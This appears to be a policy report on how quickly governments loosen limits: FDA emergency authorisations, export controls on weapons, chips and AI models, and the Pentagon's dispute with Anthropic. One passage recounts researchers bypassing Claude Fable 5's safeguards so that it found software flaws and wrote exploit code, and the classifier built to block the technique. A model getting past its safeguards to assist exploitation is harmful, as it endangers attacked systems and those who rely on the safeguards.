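Some use of such drugs was already permitted before the EUA. US doctors can generally prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose, and Parasidis and colleagues cite a survey published in May 2020 that found dozens of treatments already in use against COVID in this way. Some patients also received remdesivir before its EUA through expanded access, a scheme for giving unapproved drugs to seriously ill people outside trials, though Gilead paused access in March 2020 because of overwhelming demand. The 92 days therefore measure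 the wait for general permission. Katayama and Shikano left out manufacturing and distribution, so the figure does not measure the time to wide use.

### Was the FDA faster than its European counterpart?

Ghadanian and Schafheutle compared the FDA with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) over the first two years of the pandemic. They measured from formal application to authorisation, and the answer depends on which products are compared:

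| Products | FDA median (days) | EMA median (days) |
|---|---|---|
| All under the emergency (FDA) or conditional (EMA) route | 36 | 24 |
| New vaccines that both agencies authorised | 21 | 24 |
| New treatments that both agencies authorised | 40 | 29 |
| New use of an approved drug (tocilizumab only) | 65 | 133 |

The EMA looks faster in the first row largely because the two agencies' figures cover different products. Vaccines made up five of the seven authorisations in the European figure but only three of the thirteen in the American one, and the FDA reviewed vaccines faster than most treatments. For the three vaccines that both agencies authorised, the FDA was slightly faster.

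The EMA was faster with new treatments, but it usually had an easier decision to make. The makers of casirivimab and imdevimab, a pair of antibodies given together, applied in Europe exactly a year after applying in the United States. The FDA had to judge an unfinished early trial with 799 participants, while the EMA had a completed one with more than 4,500. Tocilizumab, an older drug, had to go through the ordinary procedure for adding a use, because under European law the EMA's conditional route covers only new products.

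American patients got all eight shared products first. Ghadanian and Schafheutle attribute this to companies applying to the FDA first, as they did in seven cases. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine supports their explanation. Both agencies took 21 days, and the FDA authorised it ten days earlier because it had received the application ten days earlier. But Moderna's vaccine, the only product submitted to both agencies on the same day, took the FDA 18 days and the EMA 37, though a single product is not much evidence that the FDA was generally faster.

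All of these figures leave out work that regulators did before the formal application. In the EMA's rolling reviews of new products, companies sent in data as they became available and applied formally only near the end. The FDA did something similar for some products. Rolling review can also make it unclear when a review began. Ghadanian and Schafheutle date Paxlovid's US application to 16 November 2021, but Katayama and Shikano date it to 21 October, so the review took either 36 or 62 days. Using the earlier date would raise the FDA's overall median from 36 days to 44.

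The FDA also seems to have slowed down as the pandemic went on. In *Comparison of regulatory approval system for medicines in emergency*, Edo, Kawano and Maeda (2024) followed 23 products with US authorisations up to July 2023 and found median review times of 64.5 days in the United States, 37.5 in Japan, 33 in the EU and 14 in the United Kingdom. Late applications, such as those for anakinra and vilobelimab, probably explain part of the increase in the American figure, since they arrived when doctors already had other treatments.

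### Hydroxychloroquine

The FDA's fastest release of a COVID drug was its authorisation of hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, on 28 March 2020. This was 58 days after the WHO's declaration and one day after the US declaration that made drug authorisations possible. Katayama and Shikano's sample does not include this authorisation. President Trump had publicly endorsed the drug days earlier, and according to FDLI, he pressured FDA officials into authorising it.

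The drug had worked against the virus in laboratory dishes, but studies in patients were inconsistent and many were of low quality. According to *Translatability scoring in prospective and retrospective COVID drug development cases*, the FDA acknowledged that it was relying on "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data". On 24 April the agency warned that the drug could cause dangerous heart rhythms. It revoked the authorisation on 15 June, 79 days after granting it.

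By then RECOVERY, a large British trial, was gathering better evidence by randomly assigning hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine or usual care. Its data monitoring committee could see interim results, which it later described in *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*. By 13 May, 1,387 patients had been assigned to the drug and 2,813 to usual care. A slightly larger share of the drug group had died within 28 days, although the difference could have been due to chance, and a smaller share had left hospital alive. The committee let the trial continue because it wanted a result strong enough to change how doctors treated patients.

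*FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics* defends the authorisation of hydroxychloroquine, arguing that doctors had no approved treatment at the time, that they knew the drug's side effects from long use, and that wider access helped researchers gather data. The first two reasons are somewhat persuasive. The third is weaker because data from patients who simply receive a drug are hard to interpret without a comparable group who do not. Easy access can also make people less willing to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. Doctors could already prescribe hydroxychloroquine without the EUA because it was an approved drug. The EUA added the ability to distribute it for COVID from the federal government's emergency stockpile.

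The case may be part of a pattern. *US FDA Wastes No Time In COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization Reviews*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, covers the ten drug and three vaccine authorisations of the pandemic's first year. The FDA completed every review in under 90 days. Two of the three fastest reviews were for requests from government bodies, and the FDA later revoked or limited both authorisations as new evidence emerged.

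The two cases are presumably hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma (blood plasma from people who have recovered). An office of the health department, which also oversees the FDA, sponsored the plasma authorisation. It was issued on the eve of the Republican National Convention. In both cases, one part of the government wanted the release and another had to approve it, which is a weaker check than when a company applies, though two cases cannot show that government requests lead to bad decisions.

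### Authorisations on the day of the declaration

In 2022 the FDA moved even faster against mpox, a disease related to smallpox. The WHO declared an international emergency on 23 July, and the US health secretary declared a public health emergency on 4 August. On 9 August he issued the separate legal declaration that allows EUAs for vaccines, and the FDA authorised new uses of the Jynneos vaccine the same day. That was five days after the US emergency declaration and 17 days after the WHO's.

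Jynneos was close to a pure held-back capability because the FDA had approved it for adults in 2019 and the government already had stocks, though not enough. The EUA let health workers vaccinate people under 18 and stretch the supply by giving adults a fifth of the normal dose, injected into the skin.

Same-day authorisation is fairly common. These delays come from the list of current authorisations that the FDA publishes:

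| Threat | First product authorised | Date of declaration | Days to first EUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| H7N9 bird flu | Laboratory test | 19 April 2013 | 3 |
| MERS | Laboratory test | 29 May 2013 | 7 |
| Ebola | Military laboratory test | 4 August 2014 | 1 |
| Zika | Laboratory test | 26 February 2016 | 0 |
| Nerve agents | Atropine injector | 11 April 2017 | 0 |
| Battlefield bleeding | Freeze-dried plasma | 9 July 2018 | 0 |
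| Mpox | Jynneos vaccine | 9 August 2022 | 0 |

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because officials can wait to issue a declaration until they have a product ready to authorise. For freeze-dried plasma, the Defense Department made its determination on 7 June 2018, and the health secretary's declaration and the FDA's letter both came 32 days later. Counting from the declaration would leave out that wait. The law gives the health secretary up to 45 days to decide after a military determination, according to a footnote in FDA's *Authorization of Emergency Use of Certain Medical Devices During COVID–19; Availability* (2026).

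The authorisations against New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals, took longer. HHS's *Declaration of Emergency Pursuant to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* says that the health secretary determined on 18 August 2025 that the fly created a "significant potential" for an emergency. Veterinary Practice News' *FDA authorizes emergency use of drug to treat New World Screwworm* reports that the FDA then issued its first EUA for an animal drug, a chewable tablet for dogs.

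The FDA authorised injectable ivermectin for cattle on 5 February 2026, 171 days after the declaration, according to APHIS's *FDA Issues Emergency Use Authorization for Over-the-Counter Injectable Drug* (2026). That summer it authorised Simparica Trio, which was already approved against other parasites in dogs. By then the New World screwworm fly had reached parts of Texas and New Mexico, according to CIDRAP's *FDA grants emergency use authorization for another New World screwworm treatment*. The government made the declaration early and authorised products as they became ready, so the time from declaration to authorisation was long even though the preparation was arguably better.

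The most recent declaration, on 31 August 2026, was also made in anticipation of an emergency. According to HHS, the health secretary made it possible to authorize emergency use of drugs to relieve pain in military casualties, citing a heightened risk of attacks on US forces.

### When a declaration made testing harder

The first US emergency declaration of the COVID pandemic, on 4 February 2020, covered diagnostic tests. It was meant to make tests available sooner, but it added a step for many hospital and university laboratories. These laboratories often develop tests for their own use, and for decades the FDA had mostly chosen not to enforce its approval requirements against them. Once the declaration was in force, the FDA expected them to obtain an emergency use authorization (EUA) before using their own coronavirus tests on patients.

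On 29 February, after 25 days, the FDA began letting qualified laboratories test before it had reviewed their requests. Faulty kits that the government's own disease control agency sent out in early February also contributed to the American shortage of tests. They made the FDA's earlier rule more damaging, because laboratories with a working alternative had to wait for review before using it. *Deadly Delay*, an article by Barbara Evans and Ellen Wright Clayton cited by Parasidis and colleagues, discusses the FDA's role.

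During the spring the FDA went much further in the other direction, issuing "umbrella" authorisations that let whole categories of tests onto the market before the agency had evaluated them individually. On 21 July it ended this policy and returned to judging antibody tests case by case. FDLI presents the policy as a judgement that some unreliable tests were better than too few. This is plausible when there is almost no testing, but a false result can send an infected person back to work.

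By the mpox outbreak, the FDA had a smoother arrangement. Laboratories could notify the agency that they were using their own mpox test. In October 2022 the FDA published lists of the laboratories that had done so, and said it had not reviewed their evidence.

### Why deliberate-infection trials stayed off the table

No vaccine developer ran a human challenge trial for the coronavirus in 2020, although deliberately infecting volunteers might have saved time. In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers have to wait until enough participants catch the disease by chance, so they need to enrol many people. Ghadanian and Schafheutle list planned enrolments of 44,000 for the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, 40,000 for Janssen's and 30,000 for Moderna's. In a challenge trial, researchers expose every participant on purpose, so they can get an answer from far fewer people without waiting for an outbreak to reach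 them.

Opponents argued that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill, and that results from healthy young adults might not apply to the old people who most needed a vaccine. Supporters replied that informed adults could accept a small risk when a faster vaccine might save thousands of lives. A small trial could show sooner whether a vaccine prevented infection, but it could not detect rare side effects, so regulators would still have wanted safety data from many more people.

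The EUA procedure could not resolve this disagreement. It permits people to use a product but does not suspend the rules that protect research volunteers, and no single official could have overruled the objections of researchers, funders and ethics committees. Britain approved the first coronavirus infection trial in February 2021, more than a year after the WHO's declaration and about two months after the FDA authorised its first coronavirus vaccine.

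The FDA also promised to hold vaccines to a stricter standard, known as "EUA plus", than the emergency law required. It did this because vaccines go to healthy people, who have more to lose from a harmful product than patients who are already ill.

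## How fast do governments loosen export controls?

Germany dropped its refusal to arm Ukraine two days after Russia invaded, but it took eleven months to agree to send battle tanks, and in late 2026 it was still withholding its Taurus cruise missile. Export controls require a licence before goods, software or know-how go to foreigners. They show official decision-making more clearly than emergency medicines do, because the products usually work already and no trial is needed before a minister can approve the export.

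### Licences and re-export permissions

A company that wants to sell a controlled product abroad applies to its government for a licence and names the product, the buyer and the intended use. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. They follow a general policy, which may be to refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve (a "presumption of denial") or to judge each application on its merits. A government can therefore loosen a control by granting a single licence, or by changing the policy for every application of that kind.

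Governments that export weapons usually make the buyer promise not to pass them on without permission, and this re-export condition can still bind later owners. In early 2022 Estonia wanted to give Ukraine 122 mm howitzers that had belonged to East Germany and later to Finland. It needed permission from both Germany and Finland, according to ERR News' *Germany gives Estonia permission to send weapons to Ukraine* (2022).

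Ministers can usually grant either kind of permission without a vote in parliament, and changing the general policy can be almost as quick. A 2018 law lets the US Commerce Department rewrite its export rules without inviting public comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule on AI chips, relied on that law and took effect the day the department published it. Because the legal step can take just a day, most of the delay comes from deciding to take it and from delivering the goods.

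### Germany's steps from helmets to battle tanks

The three parties in Germany's governing coalition had agreed not to send weapons to crisis regions. Their agreement allowed exceptions in "justified individual cases" if the government documented them publicly, according to DW's *Ukraine-Russia war triggers major German policy changes* (2022). So Germany could have armed Ukraine before the invasion without changing its policy. Instead, Germany offered 5,000 helmets at the end of January 2022, when Russia had massed more than 100,000 troops around Ukraine. It also left Estonia's howitzer request unapproved for more than a month, arguing that weapons would get in the way of diplomacy.

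Russia attacked at about five in the morning on Thursday, 24 February. By Saturday evening Germany had approved the howitzers, allowed the Netherlands to send 400 grenade launchers, and promised 1,000 anti-tank weapons and 500 Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from its own stocks. Finland still had to approve the howitzers, but its foreign minister had already said it would follow Germany.

Heavier weapons took much longer:

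| Weapon | German decision | Days after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia's howitzers, anti-tank weapons and Stinger missiles | 26 February 2022 | 2 |
| Gepard anti-aircraft tanks | 25 April 2022 | 60 |
| Leopard 2 battle tanks | 25 January 2023 | 335 |
| Taurus cruise missiles | None by early November 2026 | More than 1,700 |

The government had a practical argument for sending Soviet-designed weapons before the Gepard, because Ukrainian soldiers could use them without more training. By April, though, those weapons were running short. The German army had retired the Gepard almost a decade earlier because the army was shrinking, so sending the tanks did not weaken Germany's own defences. DW's *Germany will deliver anti-aircraft tanks to Ukraine* (2022) describes weeks of mounting pressure on Chancellor Olaf Scholz, whose party was seen by critics as too attached to its old policy of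 détente with Moscow.

The first Gepards reached Ukraine on 25 July, 91 days after the decision, so deciding took 60 of the 151 days. Deciding on the Leopard 2 took 335 of the 396 days before the first German tanks arrived in late March 2023. These shares are only a rough guide to how much time a quicker decision would have saved, because training and repairs could have started earlier if Germany had expected to say yes.

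These decisions also responded to more than one event. The Gepard decision came as Russia prepared a new offensive in eastern Ukraine. Scholz approved the Leopards on the day Washington promised its own Abrams tanks, after months of insisting that Germany would not act alone. The limit on battle tanks lasted 335 days after the invasion, but the invasion alone did not end it.

Ukraine asked Germany for Taurus missiles in May 2023. Chancellor Scholz refused, chiefly because he feared that German soldiers would have to help with targeting, which could draw Germany into the war. Britain and France sent Ukraine similar missiles that year. ntv's *Selenskyj lässt bei Wunsch nach deutschen Taurus nicht locker* (2026) ("Zelensky won't let go of his wish for German Taurus") reports that in October 2026 Germany was still withholding the Taurus while promising another billion euros for interceptor drones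 and long-range weapons. Germany was therefore willing to help Ukraine strike distant targets, but not with the Taurus.

Defense Express' *Germany Did Send Taurus Cruise Missiles, To Sweden, Not Ukraine* reports that Germany sent Sweden some Taurus missiles, which Sweden used to fit the weapon to its Gripen fighter. Germany has not yet sent any to Ukraine, so only a minimum length for that delay is known.

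### Switzerland's refusals

In spring 2022 Germany asked Switzerland for permission to send Ukraine about 12,400 Swiss-made rounds of 35 mm ammunition for the Gepard. Switzerland refused, and refused again later that year. It also turned down a Danish request to send armoured vehicles and a Spanish one to send anti-aircraft guns. In June 2023 it blocked the sale of 96 old Leopard 1 tanks that a Swiss state-owned company was keeping in Italy.

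Swiss law forbade exports of war material to a country involved in an international armed conflict. The government also said that neutrality obliged it to treat Russia and Ukraine alike in such exports. Swiss ministers had wanted the power to make exceptions, but parliament refused in 2021, months before the invasion. German ministers could change their answer in a weekend because their policy already allowed individual exceptions, while Swiss ministers would have needed a new law. The Swiss parliament voted to relax the rules in December 2025, more than three and a half years after Germany's first request, and opponents then sought a referendum.

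Strong public support for neutrality probably mattered as much as the wording of the law. Gepard ammunition could also come from other countries. The German arms company Rheinmetall set up a new production line, and its first rounds reached Ukraine in September 2023. Switzerland kept its limit, but Ukraine still got the ammunition after a delay of well over a year. The episode also gave foreign buyers a reason to avoid Swiss suppliers in future.

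### Eighteen days of controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government put an export control on an AI product that was already in public use. Anthropic, which had kept an earlier Mythos model from the public, launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while a small number of trusted partners received Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity.

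The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. It barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

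The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Officials feared that foreign military or intelligence agencies, including those of China and Russia, could misuse the models.

Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and exposed no ability unique to its new models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order did little to keep attackers from getting this help. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. Its argument also covers only the reported technique, and officials may have worried that someone would find a more serious one.

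On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), this allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use the model. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back before the public one. This makes sense if the government was mainly concerned with who would use the model, because it could vet a list of organisations but not the general public.

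The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the department's letter as saying a licence was "no longer required". Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5. The first exception came 14 days after the order and the repeal came after 18 days, but no outside emergency forced the government to lift the new controls.

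Anthropic spent part of the 18 days training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before, so the public got back a slightly more restricted model. Anthropic does not say when it finished this work, so the time spent on the repair cannot be separated from the time spent on negotiation.

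Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the conditions for lifting the controls in a letter (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic's own list of commitments also included more government access to important models before release and computing capacity for government testing. In return for dropping a licence requirement, the government gained more influence over future launches.

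Critics suspected that the government issued the directive to gain this influence. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes speculation that the government was targeting the company again. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so a government that could switch off its main product had considerable leverage. Some European lawmakers called that power a "kill switch".

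Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a California federal judge later found the Pentagon's designation was retaliation for public criticism, though a split appeals panel in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain. The judge's finding makes a political motive for the export order more plausible, but it concerned a different department and decision. There is also some evidence that Anthropic was not the only target. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request in the same month, although a request leaves a company more freedom than an order.

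The legal basis was uncertain too. Commerce often sends companies private letters requiring a licence for particular exports, usually of chips or chipmaking equipment to named Chinese buyers. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown explains that the Anthropic letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on another to stop exports that might serve foreign military intelligence. The regulation behind the second power applies to specific countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered all foreigners.

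Mayer Brown also questions whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives answers, while the model's files stay on the company's servers. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Members of Congress had proposed a law to give the department power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. A defender of the order could answer that a model that can find and exploit software flaws gives a foreign user something much closer to a weapon than ordinary online software does.

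A small customer, the California company Legion LegalTech, which has software developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order annulled. It argued that AI was advancing so fast that the company could never recover the competitive ground it lost during a suspension, according to 商傳媒's *美政府限Anthropic AI模型外國存取 法務科技商提告爭權益* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the case. The government withdrew the order a week later, which removed most of what the company wanted a judge to stop. A short emergency control can therefore serve its purpose before a court has time to decide whether it is lawful.

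### AI chips for China

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 it extended the licence requirement to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. About three months later, in July, it told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

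President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, 2026). The Commerce Department took another 38 days to write the rule, which replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review on 15 January 2026.

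Under the new policy, an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the seller must show that its exports will not delay orders from US customers. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. The government also imposed a 25% tariff on the chips, which are made in Taiwan and pass through the United States on their way to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry. He later pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

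Even so, few chips arrived for months. Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, although more Chinese buyers had licences. The first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent arrived only around 21 August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. That was about seven months after the American rule changed and more than eight after Trump's announcement.

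Beijing caused much of this delay by restricting imports to make Chinese companies less dependent on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large Chinese companies had each received only about 10,000. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law the waiting chips had already reached China.

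On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. In the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products of the same generation in China.

Two days later the US government tightened other export controls. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to provide large amounts of computing power from controlled chips to companies headquartered in China. This closes a way for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad that they could not import. The rule also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned operations.

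The same rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme. That announcement came about 18 months before the repeal.

These changes probably do not belong in the same count as Germany's decisions. No sudden event in December 2025 made the H200 limit harder to keep. Trump announced the change after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang. The summit is a poor date to count from because summits are part of negotiations, and governments can schedule them for when they are ready to make concessions.

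A trade dispute can still produce something close to a shock. On 30 September 2025 the United States published its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on listed foreign companies to firms they owned at least half of. On 9 October China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. This sudden threat to supplies made it more harmful for the United States to keep its rule, which it suspended on 10 November, 32 days after China's announcement and six weeks after publication.

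The United States and China were using controls to put pressure on each other. A government may adopt a control partly to have something to give up later, in which case a quick suspension doesn't show that it misjudged the danger. The suspensions have also stayed temporary. In November 2026 the United States extended its suspension until 10 January 2027, and China extended its suspension of controls on 16 American entities by two months, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports. Short extensions let either side restore its controls if talks go badly. The chip and trade cases are good evidence of how quickly officials can change a rule, but weak evidence of how long a limit adopted for safety would survive a war.

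### The medical export bans of March 2020

Many governments imposed new export controls in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Germany banned exports of masks, gloves and protective suits on 4 March 2020, including to other EU countries. Its customs officers stopped a lorry carrying about 240,000 masks to Switzerland. On 15 March the EU introduced a licence requirement for protective equipment leaving the bloc, and Germany withdrew its national ban four days later. By late April the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories with new export restrictions related to the pandemic.

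Whether governments loosened or tightened export controls depended on who needed the goods. Germany was not under attack in February 2022, so it could give away missiles at modest risk to itself. In March 2020 German hospitals needed the same masks as everyone else's, and a minister who allowed exports could expect to be blamed for any shortage at home. The case against the export bans was that most countries depended on one another for equipment or materials. If every government hoarded what its factories made, supplies would not reach the places with the most patients, and manufacturers might lose the parts they needed to produce more.

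Foreign pressure could reverse a ban within days. India restricted exports of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine on 25 March 2020 and removed the remaining exceptions on 4 April. Trump threatened retaliation on 6 April. The next day India agreed to supply the drug to its neighbours and some of the countries worst affected by the pandemic, and the United States soon received shipments.

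## What happened when the US military wanted limits on AI removed?

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop its last two restrictions on how the US military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and in late November it was still fighting the consequences in court. The Pentagon also has its own limit, the review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. President Trump ordered a revision in June, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has produced one.

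### The Pentagon's review of its own weapons

The department issued the directive in November 2012 and updated it in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although news reports often suggest that it does. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The US government explained in 2018 that what counts as "appropriate" can vary with the weapon and the situation. Human judgment does not have to mean manual control. A commander's decision about when, where and why to launch a weapon can be enough, even if the weapon then finds its own targets.

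The rules also cover less autonomous weapons. A human-supervised weapon chooses its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what a person has selected, as Ukrainian drones with last-mile guidance do. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines and anything that is not a weapon. Software that only recommends targets, like Israel's Lavender, would therefore probably fall outside it, even if officers approved the recommendations in seconds.

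The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both rounds of senior approval. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. These approvals are in addition to the ordinary weapons review. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also break off an attack, or ask an operator for guidance, if it cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon later changes, for example through machine learning, testers must examine it again.

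The Deputy Secretary's waiver for "urgent military need" removes only the senior approvals, according to the Congressional Research Service. An untested weapon would still need testing, so a waiver would cut the largest share of the delay for a weapon that already worked.

As of 2019, no weapon was publicly known to have needed the senior approvals. The exceptions, such as the one for weapons that defend a base, may have covered everything the military was building, in which case the review held back very little. Or the review may have led developers to avoid designs that would have needed approval, even if no weapon was refused. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because as of March 2026 senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

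Congress has gradually required more reporting. The defence law for fiscal year 2024 requires the Defense Secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. The 2025 law added an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 law also requires the department to notify Congress of every waiver. Committees can receive these notices in secret, so a waiver could still be in force without the public knowing.

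### The order to revise the directive

Trump issued his memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026, so the 90 days it allowed for updating the directive ended on 3 September. The department does not appear to have published a revised text by early December. It may have missed the deadline, or finished a revision and told only the committees.

The memorandum gives mixed guidance on the revision. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also for AI that is reliable and controllable, with commanders accountable for how they use it. A new directive could keep the senior approvals but speed them up, or require them for fewer weapons. EPIC, an American privacy group, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). For autonomous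 weapons, it is too early to say that guardrails have been removed, because the memorandum sets a deadline without specifying a change.

Meanwhile the Pentagon has been building an organisation for this kind of warfare. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve military drone operations, according to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that by early December its planners had near-term deadlines to start it. People still pilot many drones, so the new command does not show that the approvals have been loosened, but it creates a large user with an interest in loosening them.

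Congress may make the review harder to remove. On 10 June, five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would write the existing review into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would also require weapons to record how they selected targets and to let operators supervise them, stop them and take manual control. The draft forbids the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it does not include a proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

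The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, which may help explain why the committee's Republican majority accepted language that largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats. If it became law, the department could no longer abolish the review by rewriting its own directive. How much this would matter in a war depends partly on whether Congress kept the Deputy Secretary's power to waive the review, and partly on whether the testers had enough staff. The draft would have the weapons checked by an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds, and an understaffed review can become a formality even if the law doesn't change.

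### The two uses that Anthropic excluded

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In it, Judge Rita Lin sets out the facts that neither side contests. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms. They permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

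These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the terms. For a long time, the prohibitions caused no recorded trouble. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

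That autumn the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic defended its prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and that mistakes could have grave consequences. If so, the capability was unfinished as well as held back. With surveillance, the company was more worried about what AI could already do. It argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be abusive. It also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than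 its user intended.

At a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic apparently offered a way to make exceptions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, recalled its leaders saying that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get permission. This resembles the waiver in Directive 3000.09, except that a company would grant it. Michael later described Anthropic as demanding an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any such role beyond its usage policy, but an officer would understandably not want to call a supplier for permission during an operation.

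### The ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and anyone connected with the Pentagon. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they treat Claude as both essential and too dangerous to use.

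Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Just over an hour after Trump's order, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

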